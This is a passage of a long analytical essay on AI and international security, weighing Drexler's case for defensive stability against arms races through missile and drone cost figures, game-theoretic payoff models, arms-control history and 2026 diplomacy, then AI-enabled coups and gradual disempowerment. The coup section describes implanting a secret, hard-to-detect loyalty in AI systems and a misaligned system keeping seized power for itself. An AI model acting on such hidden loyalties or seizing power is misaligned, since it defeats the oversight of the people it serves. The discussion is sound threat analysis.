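The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has predicted that AI's most important effect on cyber security up to 2027 will very probably come from its use in finding flaws and working out how to exploit them. The OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates, because AI was helping attackers find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale.

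Organisations that ignore such warnings will not benefit from better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which favours the defender at high levels of investment, matters in practice only if organisations make that investment. Drexler would reply that AI could install the updates as well as write them. That seems right for an office computer, but a hospital cannot let a program restart its ventilators whenever an update arrives. AI also now writes much more code, so somebody has to make sure that it does not add flaws faster than it removes them.

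### Drones and missiles

Cheap weapons have raised hopes for defence before. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts noticed that $20,000 missiles could destroy $500,000 tanks, and some concluded that defence had regained the advantage. In 1978, Jervis reported that closer study of the war had not settled the question.

Attacking is now often cheaper than defending. Public estimates in 2025 put a Patriot interceptor missile at roughly $4 million and one of Russia's Shahed attack drones at around $35,000, so stopping a Shahed with a Patriot costs more than $100 for every dollar spent on the attack. But Ukraine has also built small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping a Shahed costs $6,000 on average, or about 17 cents for every dollar of attack. These figures leave out radars and crews, but they show that k can fall several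 hundredfold when the defender changes its equipment. Cheap drones can't stop ballistic missiles, though, because the missiles arrive too fast for them to catch.

For missiles, more weapons on both sides may simply mean more damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D / A)

A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at, and Q the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits its target. The table assumes that P is 70 per cent and Q is 100 per cent.

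| Attacking missiles | Interceptors | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00006 |

When both sides build a hundred times as much, the hits also increase a hundredfold, so abundance alone does not favour defence. The defender can bring the hits back below one by using six interceptors for each missile instead of two, so k rises with the size of the attack. The last row supports Drexler's point about numbers. With a limit of ten missiles and a hundred interceptors, practically nothing gets through.

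The last row is also too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the attacker had a decoy that could fool every interceptor, the risk could not fall much below 1 per cent however many interceptors the defender built.

Defensive drones may do better than interceptor missiles. They can hover, coordinate and attack one target after another, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm might be able to fill the air around whatever it protects and leave no gaps, though they are far from certain. *Swords and Shields* points out that armed forces are also developing swarms to attack air defences. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, conclude that drones could strengthen Taiwan against a Chinese invasion by wearing down the invading force and disrupting its supplies. They say this depends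 on whether Taiwan can buy drones cheaply, keep producing them during a war and change how its forces fight.

### Watching every machine that makes DNA

The spending limit that works for missiles would not work for pathogens. If a defence stops 19 drones out of 20, the one that gets through does limited damage, but a single release of an engineered virus could spread around the world. A defence against pathogens would therefore have to stop nearly every attack.

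A better AI may not help the defender enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

Drexler's answer is to prevent the attack from starting. He writes in *Coercive Cooperation* that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI systems could "monitor gene synthesis everywhere" and intervene before anyone made the organism. This illustrates what he calls a simple truism, that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything." The claim is hard to dispute because "properly positioned" assumes that all the difficulties have been solved. He adds in the same footnote that intervention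 on this scale immediately suggests dystopian prospects.

Gene synthesis means making DNA to order from a computer file. A customer who wanted a dangerous virus could try one supplier after another until one failed to check the order, so every supplier would have to check orders. The customer could also buy harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers, so the suppliers would have to compare orders. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, and those would need monitors that their owners could not switch off.

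Even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. If laboratories placed ten million orders a year and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to check 10,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a single real threat.

Structured transparency could make this less intrusive. The cryptographic methods that Trask and colleagues describe would let suppliers check whether their combined orders add up to a known pathogen without showing one another what their customers had bought. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler sketches a broader system for threats such as bombs and bioterrorism. AI would search rich data inside a sealed environment but could report only specific threats. Human investigators could ask a few questions about each case, and strong evidence would let them ask more, much as a court order does now. In the 2018 talk *The Future of Surveillance*,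 Garfinkel also looks for ways to get more of the benefits of surveillance without more of its drawbacks.

These rules would limit what people learn from the system, but the system itself would still have to monitor almost everything. Somebody must also be able to change the rules as new threats appear, but a government that held all the keys could turn the system against its critics. Trask and colleagues warn that their tools can serve bad purposes as efficiently as good ones.

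Some defences against pandemics, such as the cleaner air and faster tests that Buterin recommends, need no surveillance of this kind. They also fit Jervis's safest case unusually well, because an air filter plainly threatens no one. They might not stop the most infectious pathogens, but improving them would make a country less dependent on catching every order.

### Shields that help an attacker

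Most military defences, unlike air filters, can also help a country attack. In 1973, Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles protected its army while it attacked Israel. Jervis also recalls that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their behaviour once Germany had built fortifications in the west, because France could no longer enter Germany to help them.

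A software update might turn some interceptor drones into attack drones. In the example with a limit of 5, each state has interceptors worth 95 and its rival can stop an attack worth 19. A state that could convert 15 per cent of its interceptors could break through without building any more weapons. Drexler proposes deploying "precisely constrained" weapons. The constraint would have to be physical, because a state can change any software it controls. It could be a battery too small for a flight to the border and back, or a launcher fixed in concrete.

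Nuclear weapons make shields even more dangerous. If a state has a shield that stops 95 per cent of warheads and its rival launches 1,000, 50 will get through, and the shield will not save the country. But if the state strikes first and destroys 900 of the warheads on the ground, the rival can launch only 100, and five will get through. The shield is therefore much more useful to a state that strikes first than to one that is attacked first. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

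Drexler calls for coordinated deployment, which would help if both states built their shields at the same pace and removed missiles as they went. But if attack starts with a very large advantage, a partial shift towards defence could still leave both states worse off than before. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as attack gains, and then rises again as attack gains further.

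### Weapons that nobody expected

A treaty can limit known weapons such as attack drones, but not weapons that nobody has thought of yet. An AI that designs defences in weeks could also design ways round those defences. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that an attacker may need to win in only one domain to bring down the defences in all the others, and that defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore.

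Drexler's own case against arms races strengthens this objection, because his argument rests partly on how hard it is to predict a rival's new weapons. If states can't predict those weapons, they can't be confident that their defences will stop them.

He could reply that any physical weapon has to come out of a factory, so inspectors could watch for unexplained production instead of looking for particular weapons. He also expects AI to test planned defences by searching for ways to beat them. Both would help, especially against weapons that are effective only in large numbers, but much less against a new kind of cyberattack or any weapon that works in small numbers.

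A cautious government would probably want to keep some means of retaliation in case its defences failed. Jervis thought missile submarines suited this purpose because they are hard to find and not much use for destroying one another, so each side can have them without threatening the other's. But they deter an attack only if their missiles can get through the other side's defences. If two states both wanted to keep this means of retaliation, each would have to leave a gap in its own defences on purpose and check that the other had done the same.

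## Does a race for dominance still make sense, and how could rivals leave it?

A government that doubts its rival would ever accept such an arrangement could instead try to get so far ahead in AI that the rival could no longer threaten it. Drexler argues that no government can know enough to make that bet sensibly.

### What a government cannot know

A state that races for dominance has to guess how capable its rival's AI is, how fast both sides' AI will improve, and how a war between them would go. Spying helps only partly with the first guess. In 2023, investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. A government that can miss such an intrusion can't be sure what else its rival has learned. Secrecy also hides a state's own position from its policy analysts, who can't check claims about its secret programmes.

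The pace of progress is just as hard to guess. New methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, so counting the rival's chips reveals little about what its AI can do. War is also hard to predict. Drexler points out that tanks, radar and small drones all performed in combat in ways people had not expected. AI systems on both sides would also change their tactics during the fighting, perhaps while using weapons nobody had seen before.

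This is a convincing argument that no state can be sure of winning. But racing can be worthwhile even with a small chance of winning if the alternative is certain defeat. Uncertainty is a reason not to race only if losing would be terrible and the state has a better option.

A state that did become confident of winning would face another danger, because its rival might see the same evidence and attack while it still could. Drexler mentions a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck unprotected data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that the other side would respond with a similar strike and not escalate further.

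Better odds of winning can leave a state worse off if they make its rival more likely to strike first. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and that losing the race or suffering a devastating first strike is worth −100. If a state has a 30 per cent chance of being struck, and a 90 per cent chance of winning if it isn't, racing is worth 26 on average. If it raises its chance of winning to 99 per cent, but frightens the rival so much that the chance of a strike rises to 50 per cent, the average falls to −1.

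Such a strike is far from certain. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States get there first and then copy and apply what it had built. He also notes that states usually deter one another successfully. Because the decision depends on what leaders believe, he advises the country in front not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring.

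The contributors disagree about whether uncertainty makes states safer. Sarah Kreps thinks it is the main danger, because rivals will misjudge each other most in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. She suggests a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage argues that the pressure to go fast already makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's concern is a problem for Drexler's argument, which works only if leaders notice how little they know, as Russia's leaders failed to do before their war with Japan in 1904.

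### What the payoffs imply

Drexler sums up the choice in a payoff matrix for two states, each of which either cooperates by seeking stable defences or seeks dominance. He stresses that the numbers are stylised.

| | The rival cooperates | The rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **The state cooperates** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, 100 for the rival |
| **The state seeks dominance** | 100 for the state, −100 for the rival | 100 or −100 for each, and neither knows which |

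On his account, winning is worth only 5 more than cooperating because abundance would leave the winner little more to gain. He writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate.

His numbers do not support this if a one-sided bid for dominance always succeeds. Suppose that when both states seek dominance, each has an even chance of winning, so the average result is 0. If the rival cooperates, a state gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking dominance. If the rival seeks dominance, the state gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by seeking it too. Seeking dominance is better either way, so both do it and each gets 0 instead of the 95 they would get if both cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence that the rival will cooperate does not help, because a state that seeks dominance over a cooperating rival is sure to win.

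Defences can change the answer. Drexler does not do the following calculation, though it uses his payoffs. Let w be the chance that a bid for dominance beats a cooperator with defences. Suppose also that a failed bid reverses the result, so that the bidder loses 100 and the defender gains 100. A bid against a cooperator is then worth

100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100

This is more than 95 only if w is above 97.5 per cent, and in that range the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator that faces a bid gets the opposite amount, 100 − 200w, which is better than the 0 from joining the race only if w is below 50 per cent. Below that level, a state should cooperate whatever its rival does. Between 50 and 97.5 per cent, it should cooperate only if it is sure enough that its rival will too, which means that the chance of the rival cooperating must be above

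(200w − 100) / 95

| Chance that a bid beats a cooperator with defences | How likely the rival must be to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 100% | No level is high enough |
| 90% | 84% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 50% or less | It does not matter |

This is a better case for cooperation than Drexler's. Defences that would probably fail can still be very useful. If they cut the chance of a successful bid for dominance from 90 to 60 per cent, a state needs far less trust in its rival.

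Both thresholds depend on the payoffs. Drexler concedes in a footnote that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". A state that valued victory at 150 instead of 100 would be willing to attack a cooperator once its chance of success passed 78 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold assumes that a successful defender still enjoys abundance. If the fighting destroyed those gains and left the defender with 0, a state whose rival had chosen to race would always do at least as well by racing as by cooperating.

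Leaders would also act on their own estimate of w. Lebow found that leaders often miscalculate, so one might well believe a bid was certain to succeed when the true chance was 60 per cent.

Between nuclear powers, w may already be low. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. The United States has thousands more warheads and a much larger economy than North Korea, yet it cannot safely invade it. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could also add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a warhead smuggled in along drug routes.

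If Fearon is right, a race for total dominance between nuclear powers makes little sense even without Drexler's new defences. A state that fell behind would also lose much less than 100 and have less reason to strike first. But Fearon's argument applies more strongly to a country's survival than to Taiwan or a disputed island, over which neither side may be willing to risk nuclear war. Fearon also doubts that AI could reliably stop a determined nuclear attacker, which conflicts with Drexler's claim that well-placed AI could thwart anything.

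### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar fork by another route. In their model, two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first, which is worth A, while the other gets B from using it later. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for disasters such as war, new weapons of mass destruction or AI that nobody controls. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

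(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent. The left side is then 20. If leaders put the harm from disaster at 10, each will accelerate regardless of what the other does. If they put it at 30, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

In this model, caution is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because both countries will suffer the consequences either way. Defences could solve this problem for military dangers, since they protect the state that builds them even if its rival races. They would do much less to protect it if a rival's AI escaped control.

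Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with a chance p in each round that AGI does not arrive. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is what a country earns in each round while both are cautious, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. When c is 10, the middle term is also 10. To sustain caution, C must then exceed F by at least 1.1 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and by at least 10 if the chance is 50 per cent. The temptation to race therefore grows as AGI gets closer. But if leaders put c at 30, the middle term becomes −10, and caution becomes easier to sustain as AGI approaches.

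These results assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the risks and rewards, but Drexler says they will not. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits, along with the assumption that the two countries are alike. They also stress that countries need a way to verify each other's restraint, because in every version of the game a country will accelerate if it believes its rival will.

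### Victory, sabotage and restraint

The case for seeking a decisive lead is better than the word "dominance" suggests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make AI safe, whereas a close race would not. He also argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for good behaviour.

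This plan requires a lead that is safe from theft and large enough to use, a leader that would really slow down, and a rival that would accept the offer instead of attacking. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, do not expect the lead to be large enough. They point to the rapid progress of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek despite American export controls. The plan looks best if a rival is certain to race, because racing then gives a state an even chance instead of likely defeat.

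In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in which a state threatens to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage would start with cyberattacks and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

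Sabotage would lower w without any new defensive weapons. Suppose an undisturbed bid always succeeds, spies detect nine bids in ten, and sabotage stops eight in ten of the bids they detect. The chance of success is then 28 per cent, which is low enough on Drexler's payoffs for states to cooperate without trusting each other. If spies detect only half the bids, the chance is 60 per cent and states need some trust. Detection would become harder if developers spread their work over many sites or found methods that needed less computing power. A state would also lose far less than 100 from a wrecked data centre, so it could rebuild and try again.

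This strategy works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state cannot both protect its AI as well as possible and leave it open to attack to reassure rivals. In the United States, private companies own most of the AI and would have to accept that exposure. A rival would also struggle to tell a bid for dominance from a large project to develop medicines, so it might sabotage the wrong one.

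*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the case for restraint. It assumes that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure and that China's pursuit of AI does not threaten American survival. A gap in AI then matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. On this view, the United States should take on fewer military commitments abroad, replace some of its soldiers with drones, and put trade and investment first.

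CSIS recommends restraint without slowing AI development. It favours lighter regulation and more investment in data centres and energy, so a worried rival might see little difference between American restraint and an American race. The strategy also depends on chips from Taiwan and other places that the United States cannot quickly replace, which makes it harder to stay out of conflicts there. The strategy is most useful for raising the question of how bad it would be to come second. If coming second would not be very bad, there is much less reason to race, and states can stop without first building a new system of defence.

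### Pressing a rival to accept a good deal

A state might decide that mutual defence is better than racing while its rival still disagrees. For this case Drexler recommends coercive cooperation, which means pressuring the rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. The pressure is meant to help the rival overcome its own ignorance and bureaucratic habits, whereas ordinary coercion tries to extract something from it, such as a province.

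Drexler borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat commits a state to punish its rival even if doing so would hurt the state itself, while a warning describes what the state would do anyway. "If you invade us, we will fight" is a warning, and anyone would believe it. "If you invade our ally, we will launch nuclear weapons" is a threat, and the rival may suspect a bluff. Drexler prefers warnings because they are easier to believe and less provocative. A state could truthfully warn its rival that an unlimited race might destroy them both, whether or not anyone intended it.

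A state's statement that "we will go on racing if you do" is harder to classify as a warning or a threat, because that depends on how well defences work. On the payoffs above, if a bid for dominance would usually beat a state that cooperates but keeps up its defences, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, and the statement is an honest warning. If defences would usually hold, the state would do better to rely on them, so the statement is a threat it would rather not carry out. Better defences therefore make this kind of pressure weaker but also less necessary.

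Pressure may overcome ignorance and habit, but it can easily make distrust worse. Drexler suggests that a rival that understands mutual security and still rejects it may have hostile intent. But the rival may think that the proposed inspections are spying, or that the terms would preserve the other side's lead. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Soviet officials could reasonably see the offer as a way to keep them from getting a bomb, even if American officials sincerely believed that it served both sides.

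Drexler partly allows for this. He says the rival should be free to apply the same pressure in return, that some of its analysts will probably agree with the proposal, and that open analysis by AI could let both governments check the claims. A proposal that the rival helped write would be even more convincing.

### Changing course late

Drexler uses the word "pivot" for a late switch from competition to cooperation. He wants preparation on three tracks:

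- **Technical and institutional analysis** would work out how AI could help states deploy and inspect defences quickly. For example, analysts could find out how long a drone factory would take to switch to interceptors.
- **Political and cultural analysis** would study how governments' ideas of their own interests might change as risks and opportunities grew.
- **Multilateral bridge-building** would make mutually beneficial options familiar to influential thinkers in rival countries.

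He then sketches four phases. In the preparatory phase, researchers study new defences and meet their counterparts from rival countries in unofficial talks, and their plans gradually reach government. At the tipping point, growing uncertainty makes leaders reconsider, and formal negotiations build on the earlier talks. During the strategic transformation, governments depart from routine because the need is urgent, inspections build confidence, and fast production lets the rivals change their forces together. In the new equilibrium, great powers keep their independence, and their remaining disputes no longer threaten anyone's survival.

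The tipping point is the least explained step, though it needs the most explanation. A frightening event may not push governments towards cooperation. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union also began a huge missile build-up. The reaction matters because, in Abraham and colleagues' model, waiting until AGI is near makes restraint harder if leaders still think the prize is bigger than the risk. Waiting helps only if leaders on both sides have changed their minds by then.

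The pivot also has to happen at the right time. Drexler expects AI to bring secure software first, followed by better ways to verify agreements, enormous production, and fast deployment of new systems. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on all the others. Offensive forces depend on fewer of these, so they could arrive sooner. Suppose leaders recognise the danger in 2031, and factories can mass-produce defences from 2033. If neither side can tell who is ahead before 2035, the rivals have two years in which both want an agreement and can carry it out. If one side's lead becomes obvious in 2032, that side may see no reason to give it up, and its rival may consider attacking before any defences exist.

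The United States and the Soviet Union set an encouraging precedent for rivals changing course late in a hard-fought arms race. They began negotiating over medium-range missiles in Europe in 1981, broke off the talks in 1983 as new American missiles arrived, and agreed in 1987 to destroy all such missiles. By 1991 they had eliminated nearly 2,700, with inspectors from each side on the other's territory. But the agreement took six years and a new Soviet leader, and the missiles did not change much in the meantime. In an economy that doubled every year, production would rise 64-fold in six years. Drexler thinks AI could speed up the analysis and help with the negotiations, and that forces might change within years or even months. Governments would still have to decide whether to trust the result.

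Rivals may have little trust in each other after a long race. A state that plans to cooperate later behaves much like one that plans to win until it changes course, and a state that plans to win has good reason to claim that it will cooperate. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions over words. Early joint work would help, and Drexler suggests starting with safety standards and verification methods, which would be useful to both sides even if they kept competing.

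In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI itself can be subject to arms control. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about a country's other forces. Military and civilian AI, they argue, are so alike and so widespread that inspectors would have to see far too much. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. Such an agreement could make Drexler's plan easier, because inspectors could look for the agreed markings before asking to see anything secret. A cheating state would leave the markings off, so inspectors would still need a way to search for unmarked systems.

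Even arms makers and intelligence agencies might support a pivot to defense at home. Drexler points out that they would have plenty of work designing, building and checking defensive systems, and could reuse much of what they had built for the race. That would remove one common source of opposition, but a leader could still be accused of throwing away a chance to win. A formal treaty also needs approval from two-thirds of the United States Senate, and a later president can leave it. The United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

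### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, show how far governments are from a pivot away from the race for dominance. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to work on possible rules for such weapons by 2028, without deciding whether they would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

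The convention that hosts the talks has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, who complained that states had agreed to go on talking for a fourteenth year. A few great powers could make the kind of pivot Drexler describes by agreeing among themselves, without the consent of all 128 members. But the United States and Russia would have to be among them, and both resisted binding rules in Geneva.

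Britain is trying a broader approach. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree in 2027, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

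The proposal does not mention limits on military forces. It could still help a later pivot, because governments that had learned to share incident reports and accept outside checks on AI companies would have some practice in verification. The G20 also includes the United States, China and Russia. Britain has not passed a dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Waiting makes sense if Britain fears acting alone, but every other government could wait for the same reason.

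## What would happen to institutions and the distribution of power?

A stable agreement between rival states would protect people from foreign attack but not from their own rulers. Constitutions, courts and elections give people some protection from their rulers, and so do practical limits that nobody had to write into law, such as a ruler's need for soldiers who will obey. A hypercapable world could remove several of these limits at once, so institutions might stop working even if nobody changed their rules.

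### What restrains power now

Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, as MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought point out, and those supporters can change sides. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Ordinary workers can refuse too. When right-wing plotters seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored their orders, a general strike shut down the city, and the plotters gave up within days. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, officials and power-station crews, rulers would not need these people's cooperation.

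Needing many helpers also makes secrets hard to keep. Suppose a plot requires 200 people, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 98 per cent. If AI cuts the number of people to five, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that the leaders of large projects also have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, though the example is imperfect because most of them did not know they were building a bomb.

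Slow projects give outsiders time to notice and object. Until now, a government that wanted a much larger army has needed years to recruit, train and equip it, in view of journalists, opposition parties and neighbouring states. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build such a force quickly and in secret. Elections also depend on slowness. Voters can tolerate waiting four years to remove a bad government because it can usually do only limited permanent damage in that time.

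Lawmakers are slow as well, but most technologies have spread slowly enough for the law to catch up eventually. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, describes a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that would have become outdated almost at once. It would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold. Federal legislation is also slow, with Congress passing only 27 laws in 2023.

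The scarcity of expertise limits what people can do with money alone. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens when human work loses its value, Drago and Laine (2025) explain that talent is hard to buy because there is little of it, people without it struggle to recognise it, and the most talented often care more about their work than about money. If AI were better than the best human experts, anyone who could pay for enough computing power could run as many copies of it as they liked instead of hiring people. Talented people without money would then lose their usual way of gaining influence.

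Cheap expertise could also help the weak. A tenant could have an excellent lawyer, and a local newspaper could have an accountant able to untangle a minister's finances. How much this helps depends on the gap between cheap and expensive AI, because a good lawyer is not much use to a tenant whose landlord has a far better one.

### Seizing a state with an AI workforce

A small group could exploit the loss of these restraints to take over a government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could make this possible without the broad human support that coups have needed. Hadshar describes several ways to gain control of an automated army. A head of state could have its AI systems trained to obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give the systems a secret loyalty, which might survive into later generations of AI and be very hard to detect.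 A company or country far ahead in cyberattack capabilities could also hack the army.

Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. A shortage of willing soldiers therefore cannot be the main reason mature democracies almost never have coups. The failure in Berlin suggests a better reason, that plotters have to govern afterwards. An AI workforce might therefore matter most after the coup, when it could keep the ministries and power stations running while the human staff stayed at home.

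There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup would be easy. Armed forces have a strong incentive to test their AI systems carefully, most powerful people would lose from somebody else's coup, and whoever seized one government would still face all the others. Drago and Laine consider the overall effect of AI on coups uncertain. An automated army would need fewer people's cooperation, but its programmers could limit who may give which orders, and a rule in code may be more reliable than a custom among officers. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, and a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it easy for a misaligned system to keep the power for itself.

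Drexler's premise that AI is steerable is less reassuring, because a system that faithfully carries out the tasks people set is exactly what a plotter needs. Better steering reduces the danger from AI with its own aims but increases the danger from people. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI that refuses illegal orders. This would replace some of the protection that soldiers' consciences now provide, but plotters usually claim that the law is on their side. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice-president had taken over, as the constitution provided. To refuse their orders, a law-abiding AI would have had to work out that the announcement was false.

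### Losing influence without a coup

Governments might also stop serving their people because they no longer needed them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. A state funded by taxes on its people's work gains by educating them and keeping them healthy, but a state funded by oil can neglect them, and so could one funded by taxes on a few AI companies. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse because AI would keep improving, would never run out, and could also replace people in the army and civil service.

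Their evidence shows that the curse is not automatic. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea cut infant deaths only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, did better still and has saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth per person.

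Rich democracies today resemble Norway far more than Equatorial Guinea, which is the best reason to think they could escape the intelligence curse. But Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two autocracies, argue that rulers' policies reflect what they see as threats to their rule. If some autocrats share oil money because they fear a revolt, an automated police force would remove that reason. The curse and the risk of coups would then make each other worse.

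Another reply, based on Drexler's abundance, is that generosity would cost very little. If output grew fifteenfold and ordinary people received only 5 per cent of it, they would still have the equivalent of three-quarters of today's total output. They could live well on that, but they would depend on a gift. They could only ask the state not to cut their payments, without the leverage workers have when they can threaten to leave an employer who mistreats them. Even in Drago and Laine's best case, a much richer and more unequal Norway, almost nobody without capital can change anything important.

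In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a more general process, which they called gradual disempowerment. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI because it performs better. People spend more of their time with films, news and companions made by AI, so AI increasingly shapes what they want. Governments rely on AI to draft and apply the law, and pay less attention to citizens whose labour they no longer need. Each change makes the others easier, and eventually institutions run well but no longer for people's benefit. This can happen without a plotter or an AI that tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent it.

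*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to their paper, guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. It adds that people could deal with the problems as they appeared.

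This last objection is convincing only if people still have some leverage when they notice the problem. Strikes would put no pressure on employers who had already automated everything. Votes and courts might still work, but a government that ignored them would have less to fear than it would today.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a reason to expect resistance earlier. He complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank, so they might organise against AI while employers and governments still need them. This argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but the result could still be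 bad. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and the people with the most AI could win it.

### Which obstacles are worth keeping?

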